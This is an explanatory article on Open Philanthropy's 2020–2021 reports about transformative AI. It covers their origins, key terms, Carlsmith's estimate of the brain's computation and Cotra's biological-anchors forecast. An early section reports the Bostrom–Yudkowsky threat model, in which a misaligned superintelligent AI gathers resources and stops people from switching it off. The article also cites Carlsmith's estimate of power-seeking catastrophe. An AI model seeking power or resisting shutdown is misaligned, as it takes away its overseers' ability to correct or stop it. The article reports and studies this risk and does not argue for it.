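# Open Philanthropy's reports on AI timelines, growth and risk, 2020 to 2021

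## Why a grant-maker commissioned forecasts about AI

In 2020 and 2021 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, published six long reports on the future of artificial intelligence (AI). The four researchers who wrote them tried to estimate when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution had, what that would do to economic growth, and how likely it was to end in catastrophe. They gave probabilities and dates for questions that people had argued over for decades, mostly without numbers. Overall, they estimated that such AI would most likely arrive around the middle of the century and that the risk of catastrophe by 2070 was about 5%.

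Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a non-profit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became a separate organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), and Good Ventures remained its main funder. In November 2025, after all six reports had appeared, it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give more than $4 billion to causes ranging from malaria to factory farming, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

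### What the money depended on

Open Philanthropy chooses causes before it chooses grants. Its staff ask how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how much money the problem already attracts, and how much more money would help. For malaria they can start from the number of deaths and the price of a bed net, but they had no comparable figures for AI because the harm they had in mind had not happened and might never happen. Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder who then led the organisation, saw the same difficulty in other comparisons. Karnofsky (2016), *Worldview Diversification*, gives the example of choosing whether to spend money on chickens or on people. The choice depends on how much a chicken matters, and people's answers to that differ very widely.

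Staff first looked briefly at AI risk in 2015. In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that it would become a major priority, and in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) he put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, by 2036, at 10% or more. The later research depended on this estimate. He was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. He wrote that without the 10% estimate, AI would probably still have been one of the organisation's causes, but a lower priority.

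The size of the number mattered because of an old objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that you can justify spending on almost anything by multiplying a tiny, made-up probability by an enormous stake. Karnofsky had himself argued that this sort of reasoning didn't justify funding AI work. He replied that 10% was in a range where he could tell one probability from another. For comparison, he put the probability that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5% or less.

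But the evidence behind the 10% was thin for a number that helps decide where money goes. In the survey of AI researchers that Karnofsky found most useful, the median date for a 10% chance of AI that could do most human professions was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but he suspected the respondents were answering off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with three young researchers who were friends of his, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They tried to list the unsolved problems in AI and judge whether a few breakthroughs might solve most of them. Karnofsky admitted that his view rested on "a large number of undocumented conversations" and did not expect it to convince outsiders.

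Timelines also affect what a funder should fund, as Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the best known of the six reports, explained in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*. For Open Philanthropy, the important threshold was whether transformative AI had a plausible chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If it did, the organisation should move money towards AI and could make quite specific bets, because it could guess which institutions would build the technology and roughly how, and could talk to the machine learning researchers of the day. If there was no good case for transformative AI within 30 years but a decent one for 40 to 80, Cotra would have looked to slower work with high school students and political parties, and to broad education in careful reasoning. In that case, the people worth reaching would be those whose children might become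 AI researchers.

### Worldview investigations

In 2019 Open Philanthropy set up a small team to put such beliefs on paper. It called the work *worldview investigations*, meaning research on a broad question whose answer would change how the organisation divides its money. Karnofsky quotes the plan in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*. The team would find the debatable views behind the organisation's choice of causes, examine the arguments on both sides and publish the result so that outsiders could criticise it. The plan's example was the chance of transformative AI by 2036. Karnofsky considered it a major benefit if the work changed the organisation's views.

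Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined in early 2019 and later led the team. He described its ambition in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, when he left for the AI company in November 2025. He writes that the team wanted a thoughtful reader who did not trust the staff or their advisers to be able to follow the reasoning and either be persuaded or point to the mistake. The team's model was GiveWell's public write-ups on malaria nets. The team knew that most of its audience would never read so closely, but hoped that some would check parts of the reasoning.

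The work went slowly because the questions cut across several academic fields without belonging to any of them. An analyst had to learn a good deal about each field without becoming an expert, and had to keep deciding how much time each sub-question deserved. The team had begun with several questions about AI risk. When it saw how long each would take, it kept only the question of whether there was a strong case that transformative AI was reasonably likely within a couple of decades. By the time of Karnofsky's 2019 review, it had three unfinished drafts on that question.

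Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague who had earlier investigated which animals are conscious, later gave advice on this kind of research in *Tips for conducting worldview investigations* (Muehlhauser, 2022). He suggests that researchers address the big question directly and produce a number, even one that is "unjustified in many ways". He estimates that analyses of this depth often take one to five years of full-time work. The five reports that bear on timelines total about 1,185 pages with their appendices, and Carlsmith's report on the risk of catastrophe adds about 90.

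Authors sent drafts to outside specialists and published some of the replies. Tom Davidson's report on economic growth, for example, has an appendix that links to reviews by economists, including his exchanges with the sceptical ones. The probabilities in the reports are the authors' own. When Open Philanthropy listed its staff's main writings on AI in 2024, it said that it had no "institutional view" on the subject and that its staff often disagreed.

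One reader objected to very long reports, telling Muehlhauser that a series of short papers would let other people find errors along the way, which is how research normally proceeds. Muehlhauser replied that having different authors build on each other's fragments almost never works, because so much of the context stays in the first author's head. He may be right, but this is also worrying, because critics can't easily get at that context either.

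The programme also owed a lot to Karnofsky's personal interest in such research. Cotra told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he drove much of her work. She thought that under other leaders, Open Philanthropy would probably have paid an outside institute to do it. After Karnofsky left in 2024, the leadership became somewhat less interested in this kind of work.

### The state of the argument in 2020

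The researchers started from an account of the danger developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made it widely known. In this account, a machine much cleverer than people, with a goal that didn't quite match theirs, would have reason to gather resources and stop anyone from switching it off, and its abilities might grow from modest to overwhelming very quickly. OpenAI had also released the language models GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 was similar in design to GPT-2 but more than a hundred times larger, and it could translate, answer questions and do simple sums after seeing a few examples. This suggested that increasing scale alone could greatly improve AI.

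### Terms

*Transformative AI* is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky's fuller definition, from 2016, lists several ways AI could qualify. It might be able to do everything human scientists do in developing some world-changing technology. It might do, at about human cost, the work that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages in 2016. Or an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons might itself bring about the change. Cotra used a simpler test, which is met if the world economy grows ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of about every 25. Annual growth would rise from roughly 3% to 32%, just above Davidson's 30% threshold for *explosive growth*.

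Readers often take the term to mean a much smaller change. Open Philanthropy blamed this partly on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", and pointed out that the first industrial revolution changed long-run measures of human well-being and power far more than the Black Death and both world wars did.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. AGI would very likely be transformative, but a narrower system could be too. One that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology enormously and be useless at much else. Karnofsky preferred the wider term "transformative AI" for that reason, and because it avoids arguments about whether a machine is conscious. Its drawback, which Cotra conceded to Filan, is that it is vague about what to look for.

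Several of the reports measure AI by computation. A *FLOP* is one basic arithmetic operation by a computer, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. *Training compute* is the total number of FLOP used in training, the stage at which a model learns from data. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s about ten years. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. If a new method halves the training compute needed, it has the same effect as doubling a developer's hardware. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress since some reference year.

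The probabilities are *subjective*, meaning that each expresses how strongly one person believes something after weighing the evidence, since there are no past cases of transformative AI to count. A *median forecast* is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. It is easy to give the median too much weight. Someone whose median is 2050 may well put 15% on the years before 2036, and for Open Philanthropy's purposes the 15% was the number to act on.

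*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from having a modest economic or strategic effect to having an overwhelming one. A gradual takeoff lasts years or decades, and people see weaker systems cause smaller problems first. An abrupt one may take months or less, which leaves little chance to learn from mistakes. An *existential catastrophe* is an event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. Extinction is the clearest case, but a permanent loss of control to machines could also count, even if people survived.

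### The six reports

Carlsmith recalls that the team had an early slogan for what it was investigating: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." In his account, the "soon" reports were his own *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* and Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines*. The "big" reports were David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* and Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* Roodman was not officially part of the team, though Carlsmith traces his report to the same impulse. The "bad" report was Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The "fast" report, Davidson's study of takeoff speeds, did not come out until 2023.

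| Author and date | Question | Headline number |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman, June 2020 | Where does the long-run trend in world output lead? | Output becomes infinite in the fitted model, with a median date of 2047 |
| Carlsmith, September 2020 | How much computation would match the human brain? | 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough |
| Cotra, September 2020 (draft) | When could someone afford to train a transformative model? | Median around 2050 |
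| Davidson, March 2021 | How likely is AGI, judging only from how long people have tried and how much effort they put in? | About 8% by 2036 |
| Carlsmith, April 2021 (draft) | How likely is an existential catastrophe from AI that seeks power? | About 5% by 2070 |
| Davidson, June 2021 | Could AI bring explosive growth? | Growth above 30% a year is plausible by 2100 |

These numbers measure different things, and some depend on others. Cotra built her forecast on Carlsmith's figure for the brain. Davidson's 8% is for AGI, a stricter target than Cotra's. Roodman's infinity cannot literally happen, and is better read as a sign that the past trend cannot continue unchanged.

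A sceptic may fairly give the reports less weight because they agreed with what Open Philanthropy, which commissioned them, already believed. Karnofsky had published his 10% estimate in 2016, and four years later researchers who worked for him came out close to it. Cotra told Filan that her report supported what Open Philanthropy had already been betting on. Still, Davidson reached his figure by a method that ignores nearly everything Cotra relied on, and both explained their working in enough detail that a reader can change an assumption and see how the answer changes, which nobody could do with Karnofsky's conversations.

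## How much computation the human brain performs

For decades, people had been guessing how much computing it takes to do what a brain does. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both forecast human-level AI by estimating when computers would match the brain's computing power. Estimates using the most common method alone ranged from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations a second, often with little justification.

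In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) reviewed the evidence with help from more than 30 experts. He warned that the people who agreed to talk to him probably leaned towards lower figures. The project grew out of arguments from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Amodei had also helped to shape Karnofsky's 10% estimate, so both estimates came from the same small group of people.

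### What Carlsmith asked

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do, given the right software. One of his examples is reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, writing a program that solves it. Only inputs and outputs count, so he sets aside whether the computer would be conscious. He also assumes the computer has enough memory, and can move data fast enough, to keep its processors busy.

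He explains the limits of the question with an analogy to a bridge. Suppose the only bridge over a river is steel, and you want to build another out of bricks. If you can work out how many bricks would do the same job, you know that number is enough. But a cleverer design might need far fewer, and no particular number of bricks is "equivalent" to the steel bridge. In the same way, his figure is an amount of computation that should be enough to match the brain, though the brain itself may not do anything that resembles a FLOP.

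### Counting spikes

Carlsmith gave most weight to the "mechanistic method", modelling the brain's cells in enough detail to reproduce the signals that pass between them. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels down a neuron's long fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it usually releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to spike.

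The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith assumes that each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. Many earlier estimates used a rate closer to 100, but the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that even 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

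In the simplest model, each spike at a synapse takes one FLOP to simulate. The spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a computer can reproduce this with one addition. That gives 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar had estimated that it takes 40 FLOP to simulate how the effect of a spike builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP per spike to cover this and other complications, which raises the top of the range to 10^17 FLOP/s.

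A computer must also calculate when each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand synapses for every neuron, but a simulation may have to update each neuron hundreds or thousands of times a second, even when it isn't firing, which could offset the smaller number of neurons. How much computation this takes depends on the model. The Hodgkin–Huxley model simulates the currents through a neuron's membrane, while Eugene Izhikevich's model reproduces much of the same behaviour with two equations.

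| Model of a neuron | Time step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold function, as in artificial neural networks | 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 1 ms | about 10^4 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 0.1 ms | about 10^6 | 10^17 |

Carlsmith thought the Hodgkin–Huxley model was probably more detailed than necessary. The table covers the same range as the spike count, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because he started from one FLOP per spike and then checked how much an extra factor of 100 would cover. He also admits that his low and high values are "neither principled nor fully independent".

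The estimate also depends heavily on counting only the computation triggered by spikes. If a simulation had to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, even one FLOP per update would require 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith regards the extra computation for idle synapses as an engineering problem that better hardware could avoid.

### Dendrites, learning and glia

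The simple count treats dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals, as plain wires. Real dendrites can combine signals in complicated ways and even produce their own spikes. Amodei argued that this can't add much computation, because dendrites form a tree. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, a model without dendrites does 1,000 additions and one non-linear step of, say, 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are instead split evenly among ten branches, each with its own non-linear step, and the cell body combines the ten results in the same way, the total is only 1,120 FLOP. A tree can't have more non-linear steps than inputs, so the total can rise about elevenfold at most.

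Carlsmith points out a weakness in this argument. It compares models that process every input at every time step, while his own estimate counts computation only for spikes. At one spike a second per synapse, a neuron with 1,000 synapses receives about one spike per millisecond. If a computer has to recalculate a hundred branches every millisecond whether or not a spike arrives, the computation required could easily rise a hundredfold.

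The most striking evidence for a much higher figure came in 2020 from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed computer model of a single neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They needed a seven-layer network, which by Carlsmith's calculation takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. At that rate per neuron, the whole brain would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 20,000 times the top of his range. When they removed one type of receptor from the model neuron, a much smaller network could predict its output.

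Carlsmith gave this little weight. It was a single result, unpublished at the time, and Beniaguev's team thought a smaller network might be enough. The team also predicted voltages and individual spikes very precisely, perhaps more precisely than any task requires. And a neuron can't necessarily perform the computations of a network that predicts it, just as a hurricane can't perform those of a supercomputer that forecasts it. These are fair replies, but they don't settle how much computation is needed to match what a neuron does, and Carlsmith still considered dendrites the largest uncertainty about how neurons fire.

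Learning is another large uncertainty because nobody knows what rule the brain uses to change its synapses, so Carlsmith looked at candidate rules. The simplest strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, and take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard method in machine learning, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. A more elaborate model of the synapse might multiply the computation by as much as 30. Some other changes, such as the growth of new neurons, happen too rarely to matter much. He concluded that 1 to 100 FLOP per spike would probably cover learning as well.

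The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested a higher count, because the brain may also adjust its ion channels, the gates in a neuron's membrane, and it has far more of those than synapses. Carlsmith accepted that he couldn't rule such things out, but said that this didn't make them the best guess. He was willing to use simple models unless evidence showed that they fell short, while some of the experts wanted evidence that it was safe to leave out biological detail. The roundworm *C. elegans* gives those experts some support. It has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions.

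Carlsmith was less worried about glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Textbooks long gave a ratio of ten glia to every neuron, but better counts give about one. If modeling a glial cell took as much computation as modeling a neuron, the total would at most roughly double, and by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. He was less sure about electrical synapses, which pass current directly from cell to cell. One expert suggested updating them at every time step, in which case they would have to be about a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses to add little computation. Carlsmith left them out mainly because neuroscientists seem to treat them as minor.

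Counting parts can also give far too high an answer. Someone who applied the method to a V100, an Nvidia chip, without knowing how it works might assume one FLOP per transistor per clock tick. With about 2 × 10^10 transistors and 10^9 ticks a second, that makes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip's real capacity is about 10^14. The method may overestimate the brain's computation too, since about ten variables can capture most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. Overall, Carlsmith found the reasons to go lower more convincing than the reasons to go higher.

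### Comparing brain regions with machines

The second method, called the functional method, starts with a part of the brain whose work a machine can already do, and scales up. Moravec used the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye. A million fibres carry its output to the brain. He assumed that each fibre signals edges and movement ten times a second, and that a robot would have to do about 100 calculations to produce each signal, which makes 10^9 calculations a second. The whole brain is between 1,000 and a million times larger, depending on whether you compare neurons, synapses, weight or energy use, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second.

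But the retina also does things besides detecting edges and movement, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Scaling up from newer neural networks that predict the retina's spikes gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith treated these estimates as weak evidence for a higher figure, because he was very unsure how the networks would scale to a whole retina and suspected that they used more computation than necessary.

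He also based an estimate on the visual cortex, the region that processes input from the eyes. An efficient image classifier of the time needed 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching them takes 10^10 FLOP/s. For his middle estimate, he supposed that human-level recognition would need 100 times more computation, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that it uses 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Dividing 10^12 FLOP/s by that share of the brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

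Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up" and doubts whether the 1% figure means anything. He compares estimating it to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" More data seems unlikely to fix this problem.

### Energy and communication

The third method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum of heat equal to Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times the natural logarithm of 2. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. An ordinary FLOP on 8-bit numbers erases at least 8 bits, so an ideal computer with the same power supply could perform about 10^21 of them a second.

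This would be a firm upper limit if the brain worked like an ordinary computer. In theory, though, a machine can do almost any amount of computing while erasing very few bits, so the principle alone doesn't set a limit. Carlsmith relied more on evidence that the brain is nowhere near this efficient. A single spike in the cortex releases at least ten billion times the minimum heat for erasing one bit. Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI who also advised Open Philanthropy, was very confident that the brain would use at least ten molecules of ATP, its main fuel, on anything as useful as a FLOP. At the rate the brain burns ATP, that limits it to about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

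The fourth method estimates the brain's computation from how fast it moves information. Carlsmith only sketched it, partly from conversations summarised in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*. Christiano estimated that the brain sends about 10^11 bytes a second over short distances and 10^9 over long ones. A V100 chip sends about 10 times as much over short distances and 300 times as much over long ones. If evolution was about as good at building processors as at building wiring, the brain's computation might be no more than the chip's 10^14 FLOP/s. Memory complicates the comparison, because storing one byte per synapse would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s.

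Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, had proposed another version, using a standard test of how quickly a computer can follow the links in a large network. If each spike at a synapse counts as following one link, the brain follows between 2 × 10^13 and 6 × 10^14 links a second. Supercomputers perform 500 to 600 FLOP for every link they follow, which suggests 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* notes that this counts only communication between neurons and may miss some computation inside them.

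### What the number can tell a forecaster

Carlsmith concluded that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s was a plausible range for the computation needed to match the human brain. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. The plausible range is wide for forecasting a date, since going from 10^13 to 10^17 would take about 27 years if computing power per dollar doubled every two years.

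Carlsmith's figure is also of little use by itself for predicting when human-level AI will arrive, because it estimates the computation needed to run a system that already exists. In 2020 a V100 GPU cost about $10,000, so on Carlsmith's best guess $100,000 would have bought enough raw speed to match a brain, but nobody had the software. In machine learning, software is produced by training, which takes far more computation than running the finished model. One image classifier of the period used about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and about 10^19 to train, a billion times more. Cotra used Carlsmith's figure as one input to an estimate of training computation.

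Once someone has trained such a system, the computation each copy needs helps to show how many the world could run. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, performs 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. If it had enough memory, it could run 400 copies at 10^15 FLOP/s each, 40,000 at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, or four at the top.

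## Cotra's forecast from biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil had based their forecasts on the price of a computer as fast as the brain. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI stands for transformative AI), added the cost of training the software. She asked when a developer could first afford the computation to train a single model that would transform the world economy once people put many copies to work. A collection of specialised systems might have the same effect sooner, but a single large model was close to what companies were already building, and she could estimate its cost. The project grew out of discussions with Amodei and Christiano.

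The calculation has five steps.

1. Estimate how many FLOP it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020. Nobody knows the answer, so the estimate is a probability distribution over possible amounts.
2. Shift the distribution down each year to allow for algorithmic progress.
3. Project how many FLOP a dollar will buy each year.
4. Project how many dollars the biggest spender will put into one training run each year.
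5. Multiply FLOP per dollar by dollars to get the largest training run anyone could afford. The share of the distribution below that amount is the probability that someone can afford to train transformative AI by then.

If 30% of the distribution for 2040 lay below the largest affordable run, for instance, the forecast for 2040 would be 30%.

Most of the work went into the first step. Cotra told Filan that the distribution covers about 22 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. She built it by mixing six narrower distributions, each based on a *biological anchor*, a biological quantity used to estimate the training compute. The short-, medium- and long-horizon anchors combine the brain's computing speed with the rate at which training compute grows with the size of a neural network. The genome anchor is a variant with far fewer parameters. The lifetime and evolution anchors are based on the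 computation done by brains, either in one human life or in the whole history of animals with neurons, and don't depend on the size of the model.

### How big a model, and how much data

Cotra used Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much. She told Filan that such a model wouldn't have to match people at everything, which might save a factor of ten, but that engineers' products are often a hundred times worse than evolution's. Eyes are smaller than cameras, take less energy to make and capture more detail. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but cost far more to manufacture.

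The resulting figure is 10^16 FLOP per *subjective second*, the time a model needs to take in as much as a person does in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it needs to process that many. A fast computer might fit thousands of subjective seconds into one real second.

Cotra next estimated the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In most neural networks, each parameter accounts for about 1 to 100 FLOP every time the network processes an input. Cotra expected a model working at human speed to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. People speak about 2.5 words a second and react to things in about a quarter of a second, and a synapse passes on a spike roughly once a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 10^16 FLOP/s would have between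 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She chose a central value of 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain and more than a thousand times GPT-3's parameter count.

A bigger model also needs more training examples. From theory and from experiments on existing networks, she estimated that the number of samples is 1,700 times the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8. Her formula for the neural-network anchors is therefore:

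training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

Here F is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and H is the *horizon length*, the number of subjective seconds that one sample lasts.

Under this formula, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many samples. It also performs ten times as many FLOP on each sample, so training takes about 63 times as much computation. The estimate of the brain's computation therefore affects both the number of samples and the computation per sample. If Carlsmith's figure were 100 times too low, training would take about 4,000 times as much computation as Cotra estimated.

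Cotra tried the formula on a smaller problem, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. She guessed that this would take a network somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and running at 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. People need an hour or more to get good at a game, so she made each sample 3,600 subjective seconds long. The formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $200 million at 10^17 FLOP per dollar, an optimistic price for 2020. She wasn't surprised that nobody had spent that much on something with so little commercial value.

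### Horizon length

Horizon length is how long a model has to act before anyone can tell how well it did. Cotra gave Filan several examples. A language model's prediction can be checked after one word, while a player of the strategy game StarCraft may have to wait ten minutes to find out who won. A student might spend an hour on a hard maths problem before looking up the answer, and an animal lives for years before it is clear whether it has reproduced. In each case the whole period counts as one sample, so training with a horizon a million times longer takes a million times more computation. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible and called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

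Cotra thought that models with short horizons could still automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the paid work people did in 2020, including routine coding and the jobs of many personal assistants. To automate a call centre, a company could train a model on text from the internet, then on transcripts of real calls, and finally on ratings from customers. Much of what the model has to learn is how to write sensible English, and it gets feedback on that at every word.

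But automating 5% of work wouldn't make the economy grow ten times as fast. For that, she thought, a model would have to replace workers across much of the economy or do the hardest parts of scientific research. Either way, it would have to learn unfamiliar things about as quickly as a person does, and existing training methods were far from achieving that. AlphaStar, the StarCraft program built by the AI company DeepMind, played for 400,000 subjective years, while human professionals train for a few. GPT-3 was trained on text equivalent to 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language.

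Researchers had used the same basic training algorithm for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, so Cotra doubted that they would soon design one that learned as quickly as people do. She thought they were more likely to use the slow algorithm to train a model that develops its own, faster way of learning, which is called *meta-learning*. Natural selection probably gave humans their ability to learn quickly, and it works over generations lasting months or years. Telling which of two models learns better might take as long in subjective time.

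Cotra also gave several reasons why the horizon might be much shorter. Trainers can reward a step that usually leads to good results without waiting for the results, as parents praise a child for brushing their teeth. A long decision may break down into short pieces of reasoning that a model can learn separately and then string together. Some skills also carry over from short tasks to long ones, so a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic from small sums should be able to do very large ones. Good strategy may also matter less than it seems. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 planned only about two minutes ahead in games lasting about 20, but it fought so well that its mediocre strategy was enough.

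A real training run would probably mix tasks of many lengths, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. In one simple model, Cotra supposed that developers devote a fixed share of the data to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains to the next shortest, and so on, from one second up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80%, and 4.4 years if it is 20%. She didn't know of any evidence that would settle which was closer to the truth.

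She therefore split the possibilities into ranges, with boundaries she called somewhat arbitrary. The short-horizon anchor covers one second to 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds. The medium-horizon anchor runs from 17 minutes to about 12 days, with a median of nearly nine hours. The long-horizon anchor goes up to 32 years, with a median of about one year. The median training compute for the three anchors is 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38 FLOP, respectively.

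### A lifetime, a genome and the whole of evolution

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs in a billion seconds, or about 32 years, on the theory that AI might learn about as efficiently as a child. At 10^15 FLOP/s, this comes to 10^24 FLOP, about ten times the computation used to train AlphaStar. Cotra raised this number a thousandfold because models were clearly less efficient; GPT-3, for example, was trained on about a hundred lifetimes of reading. Babies may also be born with expectations about faces, language and the behaviour of objects, which a model would have to learn. This gives a median of 10^27 FLOP, which Cotra raised to 10^28 to correct for the amounts of computation that were already affordable.

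For the genome anchor, she started from the information in human DNA, about 750 megabytes. Evolution produced a compact set of instructions for growing a brain rather than specifying every connection, and perhaps AI researchers could do the same. She assumed a model that runs at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, 7.5 × 10^8. With a horizon of about five years, the median is 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

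Cotra doubted that anyone could design such a model soon, because it would have to perform millions of FLOP per parameter at each step, while ordinary networks perform between 1 and 100. She also had doubts because of the video game example. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a person's, so if a genome's worth of parameters were enough, a model that learned new games quickly should have cost less than $3 million to train. Researchers had tried to build models that learned complex skills this way and failed. She still thought the genome might indicate how much of a normal network's training has to involve long tasks.

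The evolution anchor covers the case where developers have to repeat the whole search that produced human intelligence. The first neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10^16 seconds. Cotra treated the typical ancestor as something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she estimated performs 10^4 FLOP/s, and she assumed that 10^21 of these animals were alive at any time. Together they would have performed 10^25 FLOP per second, slightly more than all the human brains alive today, and 10^41 FLOP over the whole period.

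She saw ways to improve on evolution. Animal populations were probably much larger than the search required, and reproduction is a noisy test of ability because a clever animal can easily die by accident. But she left the median at 10^41, partly because she might have undercounted the computation and partly because she had spent the least time on this anchor.

### Weighing the anchors

Before combining the distributions, Cotra reduced the probability of amounts of compute that companies could already afford. AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million to train. She reasoned that if that had been enough for a transformative model, some company would have built one. She ruled out everything below 10^23 FLOP and partly discounted amounts up to 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one, but hardly affected the others.

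The argument relies on companies noticing a profitable opportunity and taking it. Cotra made only a limited version of it. She told Filan that she found it hard to believe transformative AI would cost $1 million and nobody would have built it, but she could accept that nobody had if it cost tens of billions.

Cotra then decided how much weight to give each anchor. She took the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default and estimated about an 80% chance that its amount of computation, or less, would be enough. She put the chance at about 90% for the evolution anchor, which left 10% for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

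She kept this last figure small because AI had already done much better than a simple replay of evolution. By her count, AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than the ancestors of humans performed in one second. If AI had only matched evolution, AlphaStar would have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, thought to be tiny creatures like jellyfish. She would have accepted 25% from someone more pessimistic, but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%.

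| Anchor | Median training compute with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| All of these are too low | No estimate | 10% |

Cotra gave the medium-horizon anchor the most weight because she expected better feedback and similar methods to shorten a horizon of months by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The short-horizon anchor would require a factor of 100,000 or more. She still gave it 20%, partly because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next might take most of the compute used in training. In the 10% of cases where all the anchors are too low, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

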